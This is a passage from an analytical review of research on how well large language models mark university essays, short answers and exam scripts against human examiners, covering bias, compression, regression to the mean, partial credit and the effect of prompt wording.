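
At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the models' marks were hardly closer to the examiners' marks than if every essay had been given the same mark. The models' marks were still informative, because they ranked the essays in roughly the same order as the examiners' marks did.

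*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, suggests that accuracy differed because the range of grades was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. The standard deviations support the claim about Manchester, but the narrowest spread was at Nottingham, not Cambridge. The type of work may matter more. The Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams, the Manchester essays all came from coursework, and Nottingham had a mixture.

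In the project's research paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested the chosen prompts on the 608 essays not used to choose them. No model did best at every university. GPT-5.4 agreed best with the examiners at Cambridge but was worst at ranking essays at Manchester Metropolitan, where Claude did best.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at generosity in a smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays under four conditions. One academic marked each essay on seven criteria, and the examiners' overall marks averaged 66.1.

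With the rubric and one essay per chat, GPT-4o averaged 1.2 marks higher than the examiners, which could be chance, and GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 lower. When the essays followed one another in a single chat, the two versions averaged 7.1 and 7.3 marks higher than the examiners. When given examiners' marks, with or without their written feedback, both versions still marked between 2 and about 5 marks too high. GPT-5.1 therefore went from strict to generous, a difference of nearly 11 marks, when the same essays were marked in a single chat with the same rubric. Kay and colleagues could not explain why marks were higher in a single chat, and they did not test whether the marks rose as the chat went on.

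Some errors were also larger than the overall averages showed. GPT-4o marked content 16.1 points too high in one condition and presentation 8 points too low in another. On individual essays, the difference between a model's overall mark and the examiner's ranged from −24 to +21 points.

### Compression and regression to the mean

The usual evidence for compression comes from comparing models' marks with human marks at different levels. OpRaise found that every model, on average, gave several points less than the examiners to essays they had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. Mathew and colleagues found the same pattern on school essays. A perfect grader would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the models avoid high and low marks.

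To see why, write an examiner's mark as

H = T + e

where T is the essay's true score (the average that many examiners would give it) and e is this examiner's error. Essays with very high marks include some excellent ones and some merely good ones that met a generous examiner. As a group they deserve less than they got. Essays with very low marks, for the same reason, deserve more. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a model gave every essay exactly T, its average distance from the human mark would be

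average of (T − H) at a given H = −(1 − ρ) × (H − average of H)

where ρ is the share of the variation in human marks that reflects real differences between essays. If examiners' errors are independent and equally large, ρ is also the correlation between two examiners. Suppose it is 0.7 at Manchester Metropolitan, where the average mark is 62.5. A perfect grader would then give essays marked 75 by an examiner an average of 71.25, and those marked 50 an average of 53.75. That is "several points" in each direction with no compression at all.

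The spread of the marks is a better clue. A perfect grader's marks have a standard deviation √ρ times that of the human marks, where ρ is the correlation between two human markers, because they lack the examiners' errors. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies of British psychology degrees in which correlations between markers on compulsory courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, so a perfect grader's standard deviation would be between 69% and 96% of the examiners'. The models' standard deviations ranged from 47% of the examiners' for Gemini at Cambridge to 82% for Claude at Nottingham. Noise in the human marks could account for Claude's figure but not for Gemini's, unless Cambridge examiners agree far less than the markers in the published studies.

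The way the team chose its prompts may have added to the compression. For a grader with bias b, whose marks have a standard deviation s and correlate at r with human marks of standard deviation h,

average squared gap = b² + s² + h² − 2rsh

For a given b and r, this is smallest when s = r × h. A grader whose marks correlate with the examiners' at 0.65 therefore has the smallest squared error when its marks are spread 65% as widely as theirs. Choosing prompts by squared error, as Corsi and colleagues did, favours cautious, narrowly spread marks whenever a model cannot tell the essays apart well.

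Sunkavalli found an especially steep pattern on the Brazilian essays, where the models averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Those essays had only one human mark each, so Sunkavalli ran a check on the ASAP essays, which had two. The check sorted the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the models' marks with the second rater's. The second rater's errors didn't affect the sorting, so they average out within each group, and any remaining trend comes from the models.

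Compression remained on two of the four sets. On set 1, the computer essays, and set 7, the patience essays, all eleven models marked relatively lower as quality rose. The median slope was −0.72 on set 1, where the scale has a range of five, and −3.28 on set 7, where the range is twelve. Set 2 showed no compression. On set 8, the long narratives, the trend reversed, with a median slope of +2.04 on a range of 25, so the models marked the stronger stories relatively more generously than the weaker ones.

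Mathew and colleagues happened to use sets 1 and 7, as did Kundu and Barbosa. Mathew and colleagues sorted essays by one rater's mark and measured the models against that same mark, so their method doesn't rule out regression to the mean. Sunkavalli's check supports their conclusion for those two sets, but it gives no reason to expect the same result on every kind of essay.

The broadest recent test also points to real compression. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of American school essays marked from 1 to 6. Of the models' marks, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks, and the typical model's marks had 62% of the human spread. Two human raters agree on these essays with a QWK of 0.745. If we take that as ρ, a perfect grader's marks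 would have about 86% of the human spread.

The models gave essays that humans marked at 6 an average of 4.00, and essays that humans marked at 1 an average of 2.15. By the same arithmetic, a perfect grader would have given them about 5.2 and 1.5. Regression to the mean therefore explains roughly two fifths of the gap between human and model marks at each end, and the models' marking tendencies explain the rest.

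The models had a different problem with the bioscience essays, which they mostly failed to rank in the examiners' order. Pooling all the criteria and conditions, Kay and colleagues found that each extra mark from the examiner went with only 0.038 of an extra mark from the models. For an essay the examiner marked at 50, a model would be expected to give about 16 marks more, and for one marked at 80, about 13 fewer. Even if examiners' marks correlated with each other at only 0.47, regression to the mean would explain about half of these gaps. Kay and colleagues describe the rest as compression, but the spread of the models' marks on the criteria was 28% to 76% of the examiners'. If the models had only compressed the examiners' marks, the slope would have been at least 0.28 instead of 0.038.

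### Which essays the models mark up or down

Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays on which models and humans differed most. The models marked short, undeveloped essays too high, often with the comment that the essay had addressed the question. They took marks off long, well-argued essays for small mistakes in spelling and grammar. The human raters evidently forgave such mistakes, since a grammar checker found at least one error in every essay that they had given full marks.

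That explanation rests on essays chosen because the disagreement was large, and nobody varied the errors while keeping the rest of the essay fixed. Mathew and colleagues also counted the praise and criticism in the models' written comments and used the counts to predict the marks. On the patience essays, the strongest predictor was praise for the writer's ideas for GPT-4.1 and criticism of spelling, punctuation and grammar for GPT-3.5. But each model wrote its comments along with its mark, so the comments may justify the mark without having caused it.

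The evidence about length is firmer. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, the rank correlation between length and mark was 0.73 for humans and 0.42 for the typical model. The typical model marked the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. On 36 essays, at least two thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human mark. They under-marked 24 of these, which had a median length of 674 words, and over-marked the other 12, which had a median of 236.

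OpRaise reports the opposite. Its models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary and had more complex sentences, while human marks were almost unrelated to any of these. Both findings can be true if length affects the models' marks about equally in each study but affects the examiners' marks differently. A schoolchild who writes twice as much has usually developed the argument further, whereas undergraduates often write to a word limit, which makes length a poor guide to how well they have developed theirs. Rangel and Davalos found something similar within their sample. Across seven essay questions, the correlation between length and human marks ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, while the models' marks correlated with length about equally on every question. The models agreed best with the humans on the questions where human marks depended least on length.

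### Why the studies disagree about direction

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of studies published between 2022 and August 2025, found that agreement varied substantially between studies and called for more controlled comparisons. The studies that report harsh or generous models differ in at least four ways, each of which could reverse the result.

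When models compress the scale, their average error depends on how strong the essays are. The models that gave 2.15 to essays worth 1 and 4.00 to essays worth 6 would look generous in a remedial class and harsh in an advanced one. In OpRaise, models and examiners agreed on average at a mark somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The average Cambridge essay has a higher mark, 68, so the models would tend to under-mark it.

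Models also differ when given the same prompt and essays. In Rangel and Davalos's comparison of 18 models, the average bias ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 on the six-point scale, and 12 models marked lower than the humans on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash was almost unbiased at −0.04, while the larger V4 Pro was the most generous. Kimi K2.6 had a bias of −0.01 but compressed the scale like the others.

The prompt can change whether a model marks more harshly or more leniently than examiners, as it did for GPT-5.1 on the bioscience essays. The rubric's format can also change how severely a model marks, as it did for Sunkavalli's models. Kay and colleagues suspect that rubrics partly cause the compression of marks, because they often separate the top grades only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which examiners learn to interpret from experience.

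Examiners may use only part of the marking scale, which affects how a model's marks compare with theirs. Students on the bioscience course typically got between 52 and 75 out of 100. A model that gives average work 50 would look harsh there, and one that gives only marks in the 70s would look generous, even if both ranked the essays well.

### What the examiners' marks can settle

Each essay in the two British studies had only one human mark. The OpRaise marks had been through the universities' normal moderation, and a single examiner marked each bioscience essay. One mark per essay is enough to measure a model's severity against the standard a department applies, because examiners' random errors largely cancel in an average. Kay and colleagues' study had only 50 essays, so the standard errors on its overall differences were about one mark.

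A single mark is much less useful for judging how good a model is. The best model at Cambridge had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the examiners, and Corsi and colleagues point out that this is within the range human markers reach with one another. A perfect grader's correlation with one examiner is the square root of the correlation between two examiners. The model is therefore close to the ceiling of 0.69 if Cambridge examiners correlate at 0.47, the bottom of the published range, but far below the ceiling of 0.96 if they correlate at 0.93.

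The same uncertainty affects Corsi and colleagues' conclusion that the models share their errors. The three models agreed with each other better than with the examiners, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair, and combining them did not reliably improve on the best one. But some of the shared error may come from the examiners, because an examiner who gives an essay ten marks too many shifts all three models' measured errors by the same ten marks. Examiner error cannot, however, explain a spread as narrow as Gemini's.

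On the first 50 of Rangel and Davalos's essays, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.748 and 0.734 respectively, practically the same as the 0.745 between human raters. With so few essays, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 is wide, running from 0.588 to 0.853. The lower end is at the level of the best open-weight models, and the upper end is near the highest QWK that noise in the human marks would allow.

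Kay and colleagues recommend comparing models with a consensus of several examiners. This would help, but it takes a lot of marking when examiners disagree as much as some psychology markers do. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.47, the average of four examiners' marks would correlate with the average of another four's at only 0.78.

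## Comparisons on exam and short answers that earn partial credit

When a model and an examiner give an exam answer different marks, a researcher can often find the line where the student went wrong and check whether the model missed the mistake or deducted a different number of marks for it. This is harder with essays, which rarely lose marks in one identifiable place. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared models' marks for handwritten university physics solutions with a human marker's, and found almost no marking error on perfect solutions but a wide spread of errors on imperfect ones.

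### The same mistake at a different price

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared human and model grading of proofs in a Princeton course on economics and computing. They took one assignment's hardest proof question, which has five subproblems that build on one another, and picked 30 students' submissions at random. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every submission independently. In the system, two copies of the model each chose a level from the rubric, and a third picked the better of the two. The table shows how often two graders chose the same level for the quality of the solution.

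| Subproblem | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that agreement with the model drops on later steps, but most of the drop is in subproblem E. Over all 150 answers, the graduate assistants matched the undergraduates 130 times and the model 101 times, and E accounts for 18 of the 29 matches in that difference. On D, the model was almost as close to the graduate assistants as the undergraduates were. A late step often contains an error carried over from an earlier one, and human graders use their discretion about whether to deduct points for it again. That may explain the result for E, but one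 question isn't enough to separate the effect of a step's position from the effect of its content.

When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error. The model often found the error and then chose a lower rubric level than the assistants had. In a sample rubric from the course, a complete proof earns 8 points, a proof with all the main ideas but minor flaws earns 6.5, and one that makes significant progress without fully solving the problem earns 5. A grader who thinks a gap leaves the problem unsolved therefore takes off 3 points, rather than the 1.5 they would take off if they thought it was minor.

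The model also marked down work in which the assistants saw little wrong. It chose a lower level when students skipped steps, even if the course's conventions allowed this. It sometimes penalised a method that differed from the instructor's, despite an instruction in capitals that the two didn't have to match. The assistants knew the course's conventions, whereas the model had only the problem, the rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's work. A mathematician from another university given the same papers might also have marked down the skipped steps, so some of the model's apparent severity may come from missing information.

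The percentages don't show how many marks the students lost because of this. They count a disagreement of one level the same as one of four, and the finding that the model was harsher comes from the researchers' reading of the disputed answers, not from an average difference. The study covers only one question, one course and one small model, chosen for the course in spring 2025. With 30 students, the 95% interval for the graduate assistants' overall agreement with the model runs from 47% to 83%, which overlaps the 77% to 95% for their agreement with each other. On subproblem E the intervals are far apart, at 20% to 47% and 83% to 100%.

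An earlier benchmark on other problems from the course also suggests that the difficulty is in deciding how many points to deduct for mistakes. On short-answer problems, o3-mini chose the same rubric item as the human grader for 85% of the answers without mistakes and 25% of those with mistakes. Some drop is natural, because several rubric items may plausibly fit a flawed answer, while only one obviously fits a flawless answer.

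### Half marks that come from doubt

A grader may also give partial credit because it can't decide. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), 17 small open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, labelled students' short answers to science questions. For each answer, the models received the question and one reference answer, and had to choose one of five labels: correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. Experts had already labelled all the answers.

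To find out which answers were hard to grade, Cong and colleagues adapted the Rasch model:

log-odds of choosing the experts' label = A − D + U

A is the model's ability as a grader, D is the difficulty of labelling the answer, and U allows for a model being unusually good or bad on a particular question. The answers were then sorted into five groups by D. Gemma 3 12B, the best model on the broader of the two datasets, matched the experts on 55% of all answers but only 17% of the hardest group. As the answers got harder, the models increasingly labelled correct, contradictory, irrelevant and off-subject answers as "partially correct". The models often labelled hard answers that were partially correct as "correct".

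Some of this pattern follows from the method. D is high when most of the models chose the wrong label, so the hardest group necessarily contains many errors. Labelling a partially correct answer "partially correct" is also never an error. But the method doesn't explain why the models' errors on the other four kinds of answer fall under that label. Cong and colleagues suggest that the models use it as a default when the evidence is weak or mixed.

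A grader that is unsure of the right mark can reduce its expected squared error by choosing the middle one. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a partially correct one 0.5 and anything else 0, and that a grader thinks an answer is equally likely to deserve 1 or 0. Giving either of those marks has an expected squared error of 0.5, because the grader has an even chance of being wrong by a whole mark. Giving 0.5 is certain to be wrong, but only by half a mark, so its squared error is 0.25, the lowest of the three. Nobody told these models to minimise squared error, so this calculation shows why hedging can help a grader, but not that the models chose their marks for this reason.

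If a grader hedges like this, a correct answer in unusual words loses half a mark and a contradictory answer gains half a mark. With equal numbers of each, the grader's bias is zero, but its frequent half marks make it look generous with partial credit. GPT-4o mini, which gave so many half marks in Jukiewicz's study, may have been hedging or may have applied a broad definition of "almost correct", and the share of half marks isn't enough to distinguish the two. Averaging several runs creates the same ambiguity. A model that gives full marks in six runs and zero in four has an average of 0.6, even though no run gave partial credit.

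Cong and colleagues recommend breaking the decision into smaller ones, such as whether the answer is relevant, whether it contains a correct statement, whether it contradicts the reference and whether it is complete.

### Building partial credit from yes-or-no items

In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) used GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to grade students' written explanations of their reasoning on three problems. The students were taking an introductory mechanics course at the University of Central Florida. Each problem had a three-item rubric, and Chen and Wan instructed the model to score each item 1 or 0, never 0.5.

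In one problem, a compressed spring launches a ball straight up, and the student must find the ball's speed at a certain height. The first item gives credit for using conservation of energy, the second for including both gravitational energy and the energy stored in the spring, and the third for measuring the ball's full rise, including the distance the spring was compressed. The table shows how three imaginary answers would score.

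| Answer | Conservation of energy | Both kinds of stored energy | Full rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the compression out of the rise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves out the spring's energy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracts the compression instead of adding it | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |

Each of the three items is marked 0 or 1, so partial credit appears only in the total, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Only the item marks show why an answer lost credit. If an examiner gave 1, 1, 0 and a model gave 1, 0, 1, their totals would match even though they disagreed on two items.

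In the third answer, the student knew that the compression matters but got its sign wrong. An examiner with a finer scale might give 2.5, but this method loses that distinction because a yes-or-no grader has to round up or down. The rubric doesn't make clear which to choose, because it requires only an expression "similar to" the one it prints. The printed expression also subtracts the compression, while Chen and Wan's later discussion adds it.

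Rounding each item to right or wrong matters more when an answer has many half-right items. Suppose a problem has ten one-mark items, and a student satisfies four, half satisfies four and misses two. A grader who could give half marks would award 6. A strict yes-or-no grader would award 4 and a lenient one 8, so severity still affects the total through the threshold each grader applies to an item. If the grader instead rounded each half-right item at random, the errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about one mark.

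Chen and Wan argue that yes-or-no items can in principle replace any fair scale. If one student deserves 2 and another deserves 1, their answers must differ in some way, and that difference can become an item. This works when the difference is a missing step. But when one explanation is merely clearer than another, the new item has to be whether the explanation is clear enough, which is the judgement the examiner was already making.

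Examiners can also write a separate rubric item for a partly correct step. Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) did this in a bioinformatics course in Ljubljana, described in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*. One of their questions had two items worth 0.5 each and a third worth 0.25 for a partial answer, with a formula that prevented a score of 1.25.

On Chen and Wan's three problems, two human graders gave identical marks on all three items for 70% to 74% of the answers. GPT-4o matched each human on 66% to 82% of answers and at least one of them on 83% to 92%. GPT-4o's figures use the most common result of five runs and the best wording found for each problem. In Ljubljana, five of six models agreed with the teaching assistants on 85% to 90% of single items. By the same measure, Chen and Wan's two humans agreed on 87% to 91%, so the two studies' results are closer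 than the whole-answer figures suggest.

GPT-4o sometimes disagreed with the human graders because it applied a rubric item too literally. In the spring problem, some students left the spring's stored energy out of their final equation because it is zero at the end, and the model withheld the mark. After Chen and Wan added explanations to the rubric, the share of answers on which a single run differed from both humans fell from 22% to 10%. They wrote the explanations after seeing the model's errors on the same answers, so the improvement might be smaller on a new class. Poličar and colleagues had a similar problem and warn that models can be "unpredictably pedantic" about wording.

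A checklist of steps also fails when a student uses a method it doesn't cover. In Chen and Wan's third problem, two boulders collide at an angle, and the first checklist item requires the student to split a boulder's momentum into two components. Ten students solved the problem correctly with the law of cosines, which doesn't need that step. Chen and Wan left these students' answers out of the study, so its agreement figures don't show how GPT-4o would have marked a correct but unexpected method.

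Yes-or-no items seem to reduce the differences between models. In the University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* of exam-marking trials, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models performed similarly on yes-or-no items but differed more on items scored on a scale. GPT-4o tended to mark weak answers too generously.

Checklists may help human graders too. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors marked ten exam answers using broad descriptions of each skill, then ten different answers using a checklist. Their agreement on middling answers, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.28 with the descriptions and 0.89 with the checklist. The 0.28 is based on only three answers, and the change of answers may explain some of the improvement.

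Tang and colleagues also found that showing GPT-4o one example worth full marks moved its marks for middling answers much further from the instructors'. A perfect answer doesn't show how many marks to deduct for a particular fault. The instructors gave one middling answer an average of 14.5 out of 20. GPT-4o's averages for it were between 9.25 and 13 without the example, and between 3 and 6 with it. For another answer, which the instructors marked at 6.75, GPT-4o's marks rose to between 12.5 and 15.75 with the example.

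### Partial credit from newer models

Among tests of newer models, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) is the closest to the Princeton study. Six model configurations, including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded 28 submissions for a discrete mathematics exam that included proofs. When the prompt asked for explicit evidence and complete justification, the models sometimes deducted harshly and gave no credit for valid partial reasoning. This wording probably contributed, since a more liberal prompt reduced every model's error.

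In a larger study, by contrast, GPT-5.5 gave more marks on average than human examiners. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had it mark 7,058 answers to parts of questions in two stages of India's physics olympiad and a university exam in quantum mechanics. The model marked every answer twice, the second time with revised instructions, and its average mark was higher than the examiners' on every type of question both times. In the second round, it still gave some credit to 20% of the answers that the examiners had marked at zero.

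GPT-5.5 was good at recognising that an answer deserved partial credit and much worse at deciding how much. In the second round, it gave partial credit to 86% of the answers that had received partial credit from the examiners, but it gave exactly the same mark to only 33%, up from 25% in the first round. A three-mark question marked in half marks has five possible partial marks, so choosing one at random would match the examiner 20% of the time. Pathak and colleagues didn't have a second examiner mark the answers independently, so nobody knows how often two people would have given exactly the same partial mark.

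In one of their examples, a model noticed that an answer was incomplete but deducted too few marks. A three-mark question asked for a diagram and a mathematical description of Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers. The rubric gave one mark for the diagram and two for the description, and left partial credit to the grader's judgment. One student drew the wrong kind of diagram and described the method only in words. GPT-5.5 noted that the geometry was not fully explained and deducted one mark, while the official grade deducted 2.5, leaving 0.5.

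Pathak and colleagues then split the question into five items, four worth half a mark and one worth a full mark, and the model scored the same answer 0.5. Across all 40 students, exact agreement on the question rose from 15% to 45%, and the average gap fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4. As in Chen and Wan's study, the researchers rewrote the rubric after seeing the model's errors on these same answers.

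The difference in direction between Princeton and the physics exams could come from the models, the subjects or the instructions. Pathak and colleagues' rubrics listed common errors, alternative methods and rules for errors carried forward, and their prompt told the model not to penalise the same carried-forward error twice. Smaller models may also be generous because they fail to notice mistakes. In Ljubljana, the smallest model, Llama 8B, gave too much credit to about 45% of the answers to hard questions and too little to about 5%. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that a compact open-weight model was more lenient than a frontier model on long derivations in a mathematics entrance exam. The frontier model's average error was 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale.

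In the most recent test, *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026), GPT-6 Astra marked 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich that older systems had marked in studies published in 2024 and 2025. The new rubric has 95 yes-or-no items for 69.5 marks, so rounding a half-right step up or down typically changes the total by less than half a mark. The prompt also lists accepted alternatives and tells the model to give credit for work that follows consistently from an earlier error. These instructions spell out the kind of convention that the Princeton assistants knew but o3-mini lacked.

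For each system, Kortemeyer fitted a straight line to the model's totals against those of the human teaching assistants. According to these lines, a student given 40 marks by the assistants would have received about 28 from the 2024 system, 21 from the final version of the 2025 system and 42 from GPT-6 Astra. The line accounts for 94% of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's totals, compared with 43% to 48% for the older systems. The older systems marked a text transcription of the students' work and often lost what was in the diagrams. Much of their apparent severity probably came from these losses. The model, the rubric and the way of reading the pages all changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

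GPT-6 Astra was still generous to weak answers on some questions. On a calculation worth 5.5 marks, the fitted line predicts that the model would give about 1.1 marks to an answer the assistants marked at zero, and 5.4 to one they gave full marks. Random error in the assistants' marks would flatten the line somewhat even for a perfect grader. Kortemeyer also compares only sums of marks, so disagreements on single items don't show if they cancel out.

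## Experiments that change the marking instructions

Kortemeyer's comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new instructions. To isolate their effect, a researcher has to keep the model and the students' work fixed and change only the wording. Habibullah and colleagues did this on a large scale with the computer-vision exam that 570 students took at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST).

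### A harsh preamble

The team marked the exam under 171 configurations, each a combination of model, prompt contents, preamble and settings. Of these, 138 used 17 open-weight models with 7 to 480 billion parameters, and 33 used closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The neutral preamble was a single sentence about a "strict but fair" assistant. The strict preamble had three sentences. The first described the model as a "HARSH teaching assistant", the second was an instruction to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from the rubric, and the third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The rest of the prompt, including a rubric with partial credit, stayed the same.

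Habibullah and colleagues count a model as outside the usable range when its MAE reaches 8 marks out of 35, about three times the human floor of 2.61. This limit is generous, because a grader that is off by an average of 7 marks per script is no use to a university. Staying in range therefore shows only that the model has not broken down.

With the strict preamble, 14 of the 17 open-weight models moved outside the range, and their errors grew by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1. Three models gave almost no marks, although the human average was about 26. Llama 3.1 8B gave all 570 students zero, Mistral Small 24B gave nearly all of them zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56.

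Error did not reliably grow less in larger models. Across the 17 models, the correlation between size and the growth in error was only −0.21, which could easily be chance. Mistral Small's error had the largest relative increase, from 3.66 to 26.03, and the error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02. The two largest models stayed in range, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so their size may not be the reason. Most of the 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the test included none of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026.

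The closed models became stricter without breaking down. GPT-5.5's MAE rose from 2.43 to 4.43, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. Almost all the error under the strict preamble was severity, with biases of −4.25, −5.02 and −2.09 respectively. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to the human floor. The change of preamble, which an instructor could make in a few seconds, would have lowered a student's mark from GPT-5.5 by a further 2.6 marks on average.

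### Which words did the damage

Two other preambles asked for rigorous or exacting marking according to the rubric but did not tell the model to withhold credit. Each pushed only 2 of the 13 tested open-weight models out of range. This suggests that the strict preamble pushed models out of range more because of its two instructions about credit than because of its severe tone.

To check this, Habibullah and colleagues kept the opening sentence about a harsh assistant and added the two instructions separately and together. The table gives the MAE for the three models they tested this way.

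| Model | Neutral preamble | "HARSH" only | With "minimum defensible score" | With "never give partial credit" | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The opening sentence alone added less than two marks of error. The ban on partial credit alone made Mistral Small and Llama give zero to all or nearly all the students. The instruction to award the minimum worsened Qwen's marking more than the ban did. Either instruction alone put all three models out of range.

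The ban applied only to tasks that did not run, but the models had only the code to go on, because the team had removed the printed results and plots from the students' notebooks. A model that treated code as broken unless there was evidence that it ran would have had to give nearly every student zero. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

The team also kept both credit instructions and changed only the adjective. The original, "HARSH", gave the largest error for all five models. Switching among "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" and "FAIR" moved the MAE by between 0.9 and 2.2 marks, with no consistent order, and Mistral Small still gave nearly everyone zero when the prompt called it a fair assistant. GLM-4-32B's MAE was 9.66 with "HARSH", 7.02 with "STRICT" and 6.41 with "FAIR", against 2.85 with the neutral preamble. The adjective therefore matters somewhat when the prompt includes the instructions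 to withhold credit, but does little without them. Changing "strict but fair" to "harsh but fair" in the neutral preamble raised the error by less than one mark for every model.

### Three kinds of failure

Two models can have the same MAE but make very different errors. Suppose students average 9 marks on one question. A model that gives every student zero on that question and marks the rest perfectly has an MAE of 9, and so does a model that gives every student a total 9 marks too low. An examiner could correct the second model's totals by adding 9 marks to each, but would have to re-mark the question that the first model got wrong.

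To separate the failures, Habibullah and colleagues took the students who got zero on the first question and counted how many got any marks on the second. The table shows five of the models under the strict preamble.

| Model | MAE | Zeros on question 1 (of 570) | Share of those with marks on question 2 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.04 | 570 | 0% | zero for everything |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 21.02 | 361 | 15% | zero for everything |
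| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.29 | 437 | 65% | zero for single questions |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.55 | 0 | | lower marks throughout |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.66 | 273 | 51% | zero for single questions |

GLM-4-32B has the smallest error in the table, but it gave almost half the class zero on a question worth 12 marks, while Gemma, which has a larger error, gave nobody zero. Of 19 models tested with the strict preamble (17 open-weight and two closed), five mostly gave zero for everything, five gave zero for single questions and nine marked down throughout.

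Models sometimes gave zero for a question even though their written comments awarded credit. Both human graders gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B entered a score of 0, while its comments listed items that added up to 10 marks. On that question, the comments awarded some credit in 20% of the cases where this model gave zero and in 43% of the cases where Qwen3-Coder-30B did.

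One explanation is that the model was told both to forbid partial credit and to award it item by item, and followed one instruction in the score and the other in the comments. If so, removing the list of scorable items from the prompt should have reduced the conflict and raised the marks. It had the opposite effect, and the MAE rose for all five models tested, by 6.42 marks for Llama 3.3 70B and 5.92 for GLM-4-32B, but by only 0.15 for Gemma 3 27B. With the neutral preamble, removing the list changed the error by less than one mark. The list may have kept scores higher by giving the model subtotals to add. But the rubric was still in the prompt, so some of the conflict remained, and the team leaves the cause open.

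Splitting the work into smaller decisions did not solve the problem either. In a trial on 100 students, four of the affected models marked each rubric row in a separate call, with the strict preamble still in place. GLM-4-32B's MAE fell from 8.90 to 5.01, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's fell only from 21.24 to 20.00, and Llama 3.1 8B gave zero on every row. The yes-or-no items that helped Chen and Wan's physics graders evidently do not protect against an instruction to refuse credit on each item.

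In another trial, the same four models marked each answer under both preambles, and a third call with the neutral preamble settled the differences. This returned errors to roughly their level under the neutral preamble alone, but used three times as many calls. Fine-tuning the models on human marks removed almost all of their sensitivity to the harsh wording.

### The same preamble on another exam

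Habibullah and colleagues ran another 162 configurations on KAUST's machine-learning exam, which had 1,038 students and a scale of about 65 points. The usable range on this exam ended at an MAE of 15.7, again about three times the human floor. The strict preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse, pushing four of them out of the usable range, and made the other seven better.

The difference comes from how the models marked under the neutral preamble. On the computer-vision exam, all but three of the open-weight models marked below the humans or within a quarter of a mark of them, so any further severity increased the error. On the machine-learning exam, 15 of the 17 marked too high.

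| Model | Bias, neutral | Bias, strict | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.31 | −1.67 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +10.44 | −1.55 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +9.52 | +3.25 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.23 | −1.38 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.90 | −9.63 | 4.70 | 10.17 |
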